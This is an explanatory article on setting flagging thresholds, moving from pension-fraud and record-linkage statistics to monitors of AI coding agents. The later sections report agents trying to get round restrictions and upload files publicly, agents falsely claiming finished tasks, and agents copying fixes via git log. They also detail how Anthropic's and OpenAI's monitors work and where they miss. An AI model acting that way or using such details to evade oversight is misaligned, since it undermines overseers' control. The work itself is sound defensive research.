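Capping the share of flags that are false suits an office that wants its accusations to be credible. At a 50% cap, the office flags only band A, catches 20 of the 100 illegitimate records and pays $40,100, nearly twice the minimum. When wrongdoing falls, 10 of the 12 records in band A are legitimate, so the office flags nobody. A looser cap can admit weak cases because it applies to all flags together, not to each band. At 90%, the office may flag bands A to C, although 96% of the records in band C are legitimate, because the stronger cases in band A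 lower the overall share of false flags.

A review budget guarantees that staff can finish the work, and it requires no probabilities. But the threshold then depends on the number of staff rather than on the evidence. When wrongdoing falls, the office fills the spare places with more records from band C. If wrongdoing rises tenfold, band A alone has 210 records, and staff never reach the 300 dead pensioners in band B.

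*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluated models with measures that assume users will work to a budget or a fixed threshold, such as accuracy among the highest-scoring cases. It argues for measures that reward good probabilities across many thresholds and base rates, such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A model that does well on such a measure is more useful to an office whose costs or base rate may change.

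### Different actions need different thresholds

The same score can justify one action but not another. Suppose the pension office could also ask for one more document the next time a pensioner gets in touch, which would cost a living pensioner about $1 in inconvenience. Or it could remove people from the payroll at once, which would cost a living pensioner $5,000 in missed rent, debt and appeals.

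| Action | Cost of a false flag | Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio must exceed | Probability must exceed | Bands that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one more document | $1 | $500 | 20 | 0.2% | A–D |
| Send a letter | $10 | $500 | 200 | 2% | A–C |
| Remove from the payroll | $5,000 | $500 | 100,000 | 91% | None |

The threshold for removal is 5,000 times the threshold for requesting a document. No record in this file scores high enough for removal, so the office needs more evidence before it stops anyone's pension.

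The National Research Council called the acceptable rate of false matches in a search of voter rolls for felons or dead people a policy choice. Florida's rules became stricter after the 2000 election. ChoicePoint, the firm responsible for the felon matching, agreed in a 2002 settlement to identify every match on its list that failed a much stricter test. The test required two records to agree on the full Social Security number, whole name, race, gender and date of birth, though a middle initial could stand for a middle name. A pair failed if either record had a blank field, except that both could lack a middle name or a suffix such as "Jr."

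### When review has a price

So far the office has had to act on a record or leave it alone. Now suppose a clerk can establish the truth for a price R before the office acts, and always gets it right. Review is cheaper than leaving the record alone if P exceeds R divided by the cost of a miss. It is cheaper than acting at once if 1 − P exceeds R divided by the cost of a false flag. The review zone is therefore

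R / cost of a miss < P < 1 − R / cost of a false flag.

For removal from the payroll, with a check that costs $15, the zone runs from 3% to 99.7%, which includes bands A to C. Checking their 680 records costs $10,200 and finds 70 dead pensioners, while the 30 missed cost $15,000. The total of $25,200 is about half the $50,000 that the office loses if it can neither check nor safely remove anyone. If a check costs $50, the lower limit rises to 10% and only bands A and B are worth reviewing. If it costs $2, the limit falls to 0.4% and bands A to D are worth reviewing.

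The zone disappears when the cost of review, R, reaches the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. That limit is about $455 for removal and $9.80 for a letter. The office should therefore never spend $15 reviewing whether to send a letter, which does $10 of harm.

Several researchers have reformulated record linkage as a cost problem. In *Cost Optimal Record/Entity Matching*, Verykios, Elmagarmid and Moustakides (2001) choose among link, non-link and review by minimising cost. *Record matching in data warehouses* combines automated and manual matching in one model that minimises their total cost.

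Review is not always practical. Block (2018) explains in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* that Elections Canada, which keeps a national register of electors, lacks the time and staff to contact people about doubtful cases, and that the inquiries would burden voters. It therefore has to favour one error over the other. It considers a false match worse because it can put wrong information into a voter's record or drop an eligible voter from the list, and is hard to undo, whereas a missed match often corrects itself when the voter's new address arrives from another source.

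### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

All these calculations use counts that a real office doesn't have, because it doesn't know which records are illegitimate. Record linkage projects have the same problem, and Winkler says that very few estimate their error rates. *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) argues that estimating them without any labelled pairs is probably impossible in general, but it offers a method for files in which most matches are well separated from other pairs.

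Belin, in *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, measured how far a linkage program's errors can exceed the level its user sets. The data came from a 1986 test census of Los Angeles, which the Census Bureau had matched to a follow-up survey. When the user asked for a false match rate of 1%, 6.0% of the declared matches were false. Asking for 0.1% gave 5.0%, and even asking for one in 100 million gave 0.7%. Belin attributed the gap to the assumption that fields are independent. Part of it may also arise because the theory defines the error level as a share of non-matches, while Belin measured a share of declared matches. Either way, the setting was a poor guide to how many declared matches would be false. At the time, the Bureau printed the candidate pairs, set the threshold by eye where they began to look dissimilar, and had clerks check the matches above it.

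Belin proposed learning from cities where clerks had already done that checking. In each city, the weights of true matches form one hump, and the weights of false matches form a wider hump at lower weights. The shapes are similar from city to city, although the proportion of false matches varies. Belin used the checked pairs from one city to find a transformation that makes both humps roughly bell-shaped, and to set the ratio of their variances. A computer then fits two such curves to the unlabelled weights of a new city. For any threshold, the estimated share of links that are false is the area under the false-match curve to the right of the threshold, divided by the total area under both curves to the right of it.

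The method worked well when Belin used Los Angeles to predict errors in St Louis. At a threshold that matched 71% of the survey file, the predicted share of false matches was 1.0% and the actual share was 0.8%. It was much less accurate in the opposite direction, predicting 2.8% at a similar threshold when the actual share was 0.5%. Both predictions erred on the cautious side by overstating the share of false matches. Belin and Rubin published the general strategy in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage* (1995). Winkler reports that it worked reasonably well on lists of people in which the two humps were well separated, but typically fails on lists of businesses or farms and on poor-quality lists of people, where the humps overlap.

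Winkler's alternative treats the highest-scoring pairs as known matches and the lowest-scoring as known non-matches, then fits a model to these and the unlabelled pairs together. In one test, only 0.8% of the supposed matches and 0.1% of the supposed non-matches were wrong. Of the 9,231 more difficult pairs in between, 13.6% were matches. The resulting error estimates were quite accurate, but Winkler chose how much weight to give the supposed labels by comparing the results with the truth, which most users cannot do.

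### Adding up match probabilities

When a model gives each pair a match probability P, an analyst can use those probabilities to estimate the number of errors. A link with a probability of 0.95 has a 5% chance of being false, so adding 1 − P over all the links gives the expected number of false links. Adding P over all the rejected pairs gives the expected number of missed matches. For three links with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.86, the expected number of false links is 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.2, or about 7% of the links.

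Enamorado, Fifield and Imai built this calculation into fastLink, the program they describe in *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*. They used fastLink to look for 51,184 survey respondents in a database of over five million political donors.

| Threshold on match probability | Links | Estimated share of links that are false | Estimated share of matches missed |
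|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4,948 | 1.24% | 15.3% |
| 0.85 | 4,797 | 0.65% | 17.4% |
| 0.95 | 4,576 | 0.21% | 20.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 removes 372 links. By the model's estimates, about 52 of these are false and 320 are true, so the stricter threshold removes about six true links for each false one. It is worthwhile only if a false link does more than about six times the harm of a missed one.

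Block's method for Elections Canada uses a simpler model. An analyst takes all the pairs with a certain level of agreement on name and address and counts how many also agree on date of birth. A 2014 check of 49,000 records found that 98.77% of birth dates in the register were correct. Typically, about 0.01% of the other people on the register share a given person's birth date. If 0.02% of the pairs in a group agree on birth date, coincidence accounts for half of them, and each agreeing pair has a match probability of about 50%. If 3% agree, nearly all of those are matches. The method doesn't require name and address to be independent. It does assume that different people share birth dates only by chance, which can fail, most obviously for twins.

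### Overconfident models

Summed probabilities are accurate only if the individual probabilities are, and there is considerable evidence that linkage models overestimate the probability that their links are correct. Enamorado and colleagues tested fastLink on pairs of files drawn from California's voter list, with 100,000 records in each. When 80% or 50% of the people in one file were also in the other, the estimated share of false links was accurate. When only 20% were, the true share was higher and the model significantly underestimated it. Comparing only people born within about a year of each other reduced the bias by raising the proportion of pairs that were matches more than fifteenfold, but did not eliminate it. This is a problem for anomaly rules because there is little overlap when they search for something rare.

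Tests on real data with known answers have shown larger errors. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked Californian voter registers from 1932 and 1936, which a computer had transcribed imperfectly from printed pages. A reviewer judged a sample of 800 links by hand without knowing which program had made each one. With fastLink's threshold set at 0.9, at most 10% of its links should have been false if its probabilities were right, but the reviewer found that 27% were, and 46% among people whose address had changed. McVeigh and colleagues' own model, which allows each record at most one match, produced 11% false links at a threshold of 0.5. They were promoting this model, but they had registered the design of the comparison in advance.

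Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, propose a way to estimate the share of false links that works with any linkage program and does not rely on the program's probabilities. The analyst invents records that resemble those in the larger file but describe nobody, adds them to that file, and runs the linkage. Any link to an invented record must be false. If the analyst adds 1,000 invented records to 10,000 real ones and the program links 20 of them, it has probably also made about 200 false links to real records. If it made 800 links to real records, about a quarter of those are false. The method comes from protein research, where researchers add decoy sequences to a database to see how often their software matches one.

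They tested the method on surveys with known identities, using only fields such as sex, year of birth and region.

| Data and program | True share of links that are false | Estimate from the program's probabilities | Estimate from invented records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian household survey, fastLink | 70% | 13% | 64% |
| Italian household survey, FlexRL | 42% | 32% | 43% |
| US survey of older people, fastLink | 49% | 35% | 63% |
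| US survey of older people, FlexRL | 10% | 29% | 8% |

The last row shows that a model can also be underconfident. The invented records gave the better estimate in three of the four cases and one about equally bad in the other. They may understate how often relatives' records coincide, because software that imitates a file's general pattern won't invent a twin or a father for a particular person in it.

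A better estimate of the errors sometimes shows that no threshold is accurate enough. On the Italian survey, raising fastLink's threshold as far as possible lowered the estimated share of false links only from 75% to 65%. *A case study in record linkage*, from Statistics Canada, warns that the usual ways of setting thresholds and estimating errors can give different results on the same data.

### Thresholds from legitimate examples alone

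An office with no confirmed cases of wrongdoing can still cap its false-flag rate, using a method called conformal prediction. It collects n legitimate cases that it did not use to design the score, and scores them. For each new case it then calculates a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of the n cases that score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The office flags the case if p is at or below the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. With 999 legitimate examples and a cap of 1%, it flags a new case only if at most 9 of the examples score as high or higher.

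The method works because a legitimate new case from the same source as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the score is useless. As with flagging rare features, the office controls the false-flag rate but not the miss rate.

The guarantee holds on average over the samples the office might have drawn. For any one sample of 999 examples, the actual false-flag rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee no longer holds if legitimate behaviour changes after the office collects its examples, or if the examples were unusually tidy. Illegitimate cases hidden among the examples tend to have high scores, which push the threshold up and cause misses.

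A p-value, like a false-flag rate, is a share of legitimate cases, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean a case is 99.9% likely to be illegitimate. In the pension file, about 1,000 living pensioners would have a p-value that low.

To cap the share of flags that are false, an office can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for making many tests at once, to its p-values. The procedure ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k times the cap, divided by the number of cases, and flags the first k cases. To flag the 30 records in band A with a cap of 50%, the office needs p-values of at most 30 × 0.5/1,000,000, or 0.000015. But a conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of legitimate examples, so the office would need at least 66,666 of them. Even that many examples won't help if the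 score is coarse. For example, a monitor that rates actions from 1 to 10 can't produce a low p-value if many legitimate actions get a 10.

### How many cases a low rate requires

Testing a threshold also takes more cases than people tend to expect. Suppose an office runs its rule on 3,000 legitimate cases and gets no false flags. If the true false-flag rate is f, the probability of that result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰, or about e^(−3000f). This equals 5% when 3000f is about 3, so the office can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after n legitimate cases without a false flag, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

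| False-flag rate to rule out | Legitimate cases needed, with no false flags | False flags at that rate among a million legitimate cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 |

A single false flag raises the number of cases needed by more than half, to about 4,700 for a rate of 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 cases come from ten people who each do much the same thing every day, they are weak evidence of how often the rule would falsely flag anyone else.

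The miss rate is harder to measure because illegitimate examples are scarce. A rule that catches all of 30 known cases may still miss up to about 10% of cases like them, and perhaps a much larger share of kinds nobody has discovered. Searching the unflagged records for misses is slow. If the pension office flags bands A to C, 30 of the 999,320 unflagged records are illegitimate, and a random sample of 3,000 would most likely contain none of them. Checking all 2,010 records in band D would find 10. The other 20 are in band E, where the office would have to check about 50,000 records to find each one.

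## How often do monitors of AI agents flag harmless actions?

The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 4 of every 1,000 harmless actions, according to Anthropic. A software company can measure a rate that low because its agents take so many harmless actions. It has far fewer dangerous actions to test on, so it knows much less about how many of those the monitor misses. The share of blocks that are correct is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous.

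### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the monitor. A fixed list lets through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. Edits inside the project folder also skip the monitor, because the user can review them afterwards with version control. The monitor checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder.

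The monitor is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version that Anthropic tested). Its instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on how to tell what the user has authorised. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks an action, it reads the same material again, this time with a final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

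In record-linkage terms, the first stage sets a low threshold for review and the second makes the decision. The slow reasoning runs only on the minority of actions that the first stage stops, which reduces computation.

The errors also depend on what the monitor is shown. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the monitor's input so that they cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's commands, which may contain hostile text. With both included, the monitor performed worse on a test set of dangerous actions. Removing all three, including the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

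### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False-flag rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

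The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones. The first stage alone is 11 times as likely to flag a dangerous action as a harmless one, and the two stages together are about 200 times as likely.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false blocks but lets through about 104 more dangerous actions. Adding it is therefore worthwhile unless missing a dangerous action does more than about 780 times the harm of a false block, as it might if the action deletes a company's database.

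The 17% is the least reliable of these numbers. It is based on 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these 52 actions, so its miss rate would probably be higher on new ones. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the monitor may also be more likely to miss.

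The false-flag rate rests on many more cases. If 40 of 10,000 actions were false flags, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%, though the uncertainty is somewhat larger because actions from the same session are not independent. A bigger concern is that the rate may not apply to other users. The actions came from Anthropic's employees, who know the tool well, and the monitor may be less likely to flag their projects than a customer's because they look more ordinary. Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 actions include file reads and others that skip the monitor. If they do, the false-flag rate among the actions the monitor checks is higher than 0.4%.

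Newer tests measure only how often monitors miss dangerous actions. In an August 2026 study that mainly tested human approvers, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands, a miss rate of 11%. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than the 52 real ones. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks as a rate for real traffic.

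Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. This is a good result for the whole system but weak evidence about the monitor, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on Anthropic's latest models even without the monitor. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to none could easily be chance.

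Anthropic did not publish a new false-flag rate with any of these results. The 0.4% rate is for an earlier version of the monitor, and later changes may have raised or lowered it.

### How many blocks are right

When a monitor flags 0.4% of harmless actions and catches 83% of dangerous ones, its precision depends almost entirely on how common dangerous actions are (the base rate). The base rates in this table are assumptions.

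| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions per million | Blocked | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

Most blocks are right only if more than about 1 action in 208 is dangerous.

The small sample of dangerous actions makes the miss rate uncertain, but this has little effect on precision. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, precision falls from 19% to 15% as the miss rate rises from the low end of its confidence interval to the high end, and from 22% to 13% as the false-flag rate does the same. A tenfold error in the base rate would change precision much more than either.

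Anthropic has published one figure that bears on the base rate of dangerous actions. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Among the flagged auto mode sessions, 2.4% contained an action that did serious harm, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, and that the user had not explicitly asked for. Such harm is presumably rarer in unflagged sessions. But the figure leaves out milder harms and may leave out dangerous actions that the monitor blocked, so it cannot be converted into the share of actions that are dangerous.

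A monitor with low precision can still be worth running. When 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, auto mode makes about five false blocks for each dangerous action it stops. When 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, it makes about 48, which is still worthwhile if a false block wastes half a minute and a dangerous action destroys a week's work.

### From single actions to whole sessions

A rate per action can look much smaller than the rate a user experiences. If each of n harmless actions has an independent probability f of being blocked, the chance of at least one false block is

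1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Harmless actions checked | Both stages (0.4%) | First stage alone (8.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 50 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The false-flag rate would have to be about 0.026%, or about one-sixteenth of the rate Anthropic reports, to keep the chance of at least one false flag in 200 harmless actions below 5%.

In practice, flags tend to cluster. An unusual project that sets off the monitor once is likely to set it off again, while an ordinary one may never do so. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this in simulated offices where one AI agent repeatedly asks another for a secret the second must not share. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each of the second agent's model calls before the agent replied. Raghav set the threshold to flag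 5% of calls in control runs where nobody asked for the secret.

The probe flagged at least one call in 59% of the runs where the agent was asked to leak the secret but never did, which is a lot of harmless runs to interrupt. These runs had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of runs of that length would be flagged at least once. The actual share may be lower partly because run lengths varied, and short runs have fewer chances of a flag. At the same threshold, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks.

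If a flag stops the agent altogether, the relevant false-alarm rate is the rate per session. Raghav therefore also chose a stricter threshold, at which only about one innocent run in twenty had any flag. At that threshold, the probe caught only 26% of the runs that leaked. A threshold set on the runs used to train the probe flagged 29% of innocent new runs instead of the intended 5%. Dividing a per-session target by the expected number of actions would not have given the right threshold either, because the flags were not independent.

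*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Gusto, a software company, found an auto mode block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May. Anthropic published this as a customer story and presents the figure as evidence that the monitor is useful. It may be, but the figure includes both correct and false blocks. At a false-flag rate of 0.4%, independent false blocks alone would produce a figure of 10% if each session had about 26 checked actions. One Gusto engineer said that the blocks he had seen made sense, which is some evidence that not all of them were false.

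### When a false block costs only a retry

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one, so the user may not need to do anything. A 55% chance of a false block in a long session would be intolerable if every false block ended the session.

A false block does little harm, which justifies a lower threshold than human review would. If a person took five minutes to check each false flag, the 4,000 false flags in a million actions would take about 333 hours. Sending the flagged actions back to the agent uses computing time and may lead to a clumsier solution, but nobody has to read them.

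Some false blocks do cost more. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user, and if no user is present it ends the process. Three independent false blocks in a row would be extraordinarily rare, at about 1 in 16 million for any three actions. But a retry often resembles the action that the monitor has just blocked. If each retry had a 30% chance of a further false block, 9% of first false blocks would lead to three in a row. (The 30% is invented; the point is that the independent calculation fails where it matters most.)

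For some actions, no retry can succeed. The monitor's strictest rules cover sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted systems, and Anthropic designed it never to approve these actions. When one of these rules flags a legitimate transfer, the user must take the time to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use. It reports that the system covers 99.9% of this traffic and that most of the rest comes from unusual or local set-ups, which it is working to include. When OpenAI described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor receives everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's reasoning, whereas Anthropic's monitor receives none of the agent's own words.

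Cases that the monitor rates as more severe go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. A false flag in this group is a bigger problem than a blocked command in auto mode because a person has to review it, and the reviewers' capacity limits how many the company can handle.

OpenAI found agents that were too eager to get round restrictions to finish a task, including some that tried to upload files to the public internet. It had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently. This suggests that it catches misbehaviour people notice, but both employees and the monitor could miss a subtle case. The 99.9% coverage figure measures only how much the monitor reads, and it can still misclassify what it reads.

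### Why benchmark precision does not carry over

Researchers need many examples of misbehaviour to measure how often monitors miss it, so they fill their benchmarks with it. This makes precision look far better than it would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests detectors for runs in which an agent fails its task. Of the 165 runs in one test, 144 were failures. Precision was between 97% and 99%, but flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. At a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs, the combined detector caught 63% of the failures. By the paper's calculation, this detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

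The F1 score also changes with the base rate, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of illegitimate cases caught. On an evenly split benchmark, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 50%, catches every illegitimate case and gets an F1 of 0.667.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 short sequences of actions, half of which lead to something unethical. The monitor sees only the steps before any unethical one and has to predict whether one will follow. The very small model Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which suggests that it flagged everything. It still scored higher than the much larger gpt-oss-120B, which scored 0.455.

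*PreAct-Bench* therefore also reports precision at a base rate of 8%. The last two columns here are calculated from its figures.

| Monitor | F1 on the benchmark | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Implied false-flag rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 32% | 45% | 7% | 0.9% |
| Flag everything | 0.667 | 0% | 8% | 100% | 0.1% |
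| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% | 0.4% | 9% |

At a low base rate, ranking these four monitors by precision almost reverses their ranking by F1. Gemma3-27B is still the better choice if misses are very harmful and false flags matter little. But a team that can check only a few flags a day would do better with gpt-oss-120B, which has the lowest F1 in the table.

Stating the assumed base rate lets readers substitute another. The 8% is an estimate of the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and the paper includes the caveat that agents may misbehave at a different rate. If agents misbehave much less often, even the corrected figures are too optimistic. At the 8% base rate, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100%, apparently because it made no false flags. If that result is based on all 500 ethical sequences, its true false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.6%, and its precision at a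 base rate of 1 in 1,000 could be as low as 10%.

Different base rates can also distort a comparison within one paper. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested ways to detect customer-service agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, a small text classifier had a precision of 50% and the best language-model judge had 58%. These figures are not directly comparable, because about half of the runs used to test the judge contained false claims of success, compared with about 7% of those used to test the classifier. At a 7% base rate, the judge's precision would be roughly 11%.

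The classifier's precision also depends on how many runs it flags. When it flagged 5% of runs, its precision was 72% and it caught 51% of the false claims. When it flagged 20%, it caught 89% of them, but its precision fell to 31%. If false claims were ten times rarer, precision at the stricter threshold would be about 19%.

It is better to carry the two error rates over to a new setting and recalculate precision there. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tried this with a detector unrelated to AI agents. On two datasets in which most or all cases were real, the detector's average precision was about 95%. On a third, where 10.5% were real, it was 18%, and the formula for precision predicted 17.7%. However, the calculation used the share of real cases that the detector caught in the third dataset, which someone starting in a new setting would not know.

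*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 answers, half of which showed misbehaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more harmless answers (a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates), though some models did worse than others on both. Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict reduced misses of overt safety violations but sharply increased false flags, apparently because it encouraged some monitors to find something to quote even when the answer was harmless.

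Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to detect insecure code. Its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, with a false-flag rate of only 3%. But the trained monitor missed 86% of cases in which a model exploited a loophole in a coding task. Adjusting for the base rate would not have revealed this, because the monitor had become worse at recognising a different kind of misbehaviour.

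### The harmless cases in the test

The false-flag rate is an average over harmless cases, some of which are much harder to classify than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless run 88% of the time. It still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one at a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks, with attacks making up 2% of runs.

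Its precision depended heavily on the harmless runs in the comparison:

| Harmless runs in the test | Precision when 2% of runs are attacks | Implied false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.7% | 12% |
| 27% hard cases, the rest ordinary | 7.6% | 20% |
| Hard cases only | 3.9% | 40% |

The false-flag rates are calculated assuming the detector caught 80% of attacks. They show that a company could underestimate false flags even if it knew the base rate exactly, because a detector tested on tidy, ordinary sessions would produce more than three times as many in a workplace where most sessions resembled the hard cases.

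The threshold can also catch fewer attacks than intended. A second detector ranked the runs better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at the same base rate, but it caught 68% of the test attacks instead of 80%.

How researchers simulate a low base rate also affects the uncertainty. They can discard attacks until they make up 2% of the test set, or keep all the attacks and give each less weight. In this study, discarding attacks made the confidence interval for the first detector's precision about two and a half times as wide as it was with weighting, because it lost information about which attacks the detector catches.

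### Monitors with coarse scores

Some monitors cannot reach a low false-flag rate at any threshold that still flags something. Many of them rate each action from 1 to 10 and flag it if the rating is high enough. If 5% of harmless actions get a 10, a monitor that flags only 10s still flags 5% of harmless actions, and any higher threshold would flag nothing.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on agents that read malicious instructions hidden in emails and other material. In the harmless transcripts, the agent ignored the instruction and finished the user's task. The researchers wanted each monitor to flag at most 10% of these transcripts. But one monitor, which judged everything in the conversation, gave the top score to 63% of them, and another gave it to 86%. Even with the strictest threshold, both would therefore flag far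 more than the 10% target or auto mode's 0.4%.

Harmless transcripts are more likely to be flagged the longer they are, if a single high score is enough for a flag. If each harmless message has an independent 2% chance of a score of 10, a transcript of 40 messages has a 55% chance of containing at least one such score. A monitor that seems precise enough for single messages may therefore flag too many harmless sessions to be usable.

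Averaging several ratings helps only partly. For most of their monitors, Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings of each action, which allows 46 different scores instead of ten. The average can separate an action that gets a 10 every time from one that gets three 10s and two 8s, but not from another that also gets a 10 every time.

An office can always lower the false-flag rate by flagging a random selection of the cases with tied scores, as the full Fellegi–Sunter theorem allows. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 10 to 5% of harmless actions and 80% of dangerous ones. Flagging a random one in five of those actions reduces the false-flag rate to 1%, but the share of dangerous actions caught falls to 16%. Precision does not improve, because the likelihood ratio of a flag is still 16.

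Breaking the ties usefully requires better evidence or a better question. When Pramod and colleagues asked the first of these monitors to judge what the agent did instead of the whole conversation, it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% limit. The transcripts were the same, but the monitor no longer treated a malicious email as proof that the agent had obeyed it.

Auto mode's first stage is coarser than any of these monitors because it outputs only yes or no. Every action it stops has the same score, so no threshold can lower its 8.5% false-flag rate. The second stage can reduce false flags because the model reasons about the actions that the first stage stopped.

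## How can a monitor tell unusual but harmless AI behaviour from misbehaviour?

A monitor can compare an agent's actions with a description of misbehaviour, as auto mode does with its blocking rules, or with a record of how agents normally behave. A monitor that relies on descriptions misses harms that nobody thought to describe. Comparing actions with normal behaviour can catch new kinds of harm, but it also flags unusual but harmless actions. Both methods fail in some cases where the action is ordinary and only the user's permission makes it legitimate.

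### Descriptions and departures

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, includes tasks that require fixing a known fault in a program. Some agents ran "git log", a command that lists the history of changes to the code, and copied the official fix from it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after it was given a report of the exploit. Its first answer was understandable, because programmers routinely run the same command for legitimate reasons.

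A departure-based monitor needs no such report, but it has to learn what is normal. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) found that standard methods of this kind reached an F1 score of at most 0.69 on agents' plans, hardly better than the 0.667 a monitor would get by flagging every plan in an evenly split benchmark. Advani's own model scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on evenly split sets. If it missed bad plans about as often as it flagged normal ones, an F1 of 0.9 means that it flagged about 10% of normal plans, 25 times auto mode's rate for harmless actions. If one plan in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

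Even these figures may be optimistic, because researchers often create anomalies by damaging normal examples. *TrajAD* (2026), which found that general-purpose models struggle to pick out anomalous runs, created its anomalies by altering correct runs. Nearly everything unusual in such a test is also wrong, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would flag an agent that found a new and good way to do its job.

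### Why varied traffic defeated anomaly detection

By 2010, researchers had spent two decades looking for departures from normal network activity, but few working networks relied on the method. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that a major reason was that normal traffic varies too much. On a healthy network, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can change widely within seconds or hours, so a detector trained on last week's traffic keeps encountering patterns it hasn't seen before. Averages over longer periods are steadier, but a small attack hardly shows in them.

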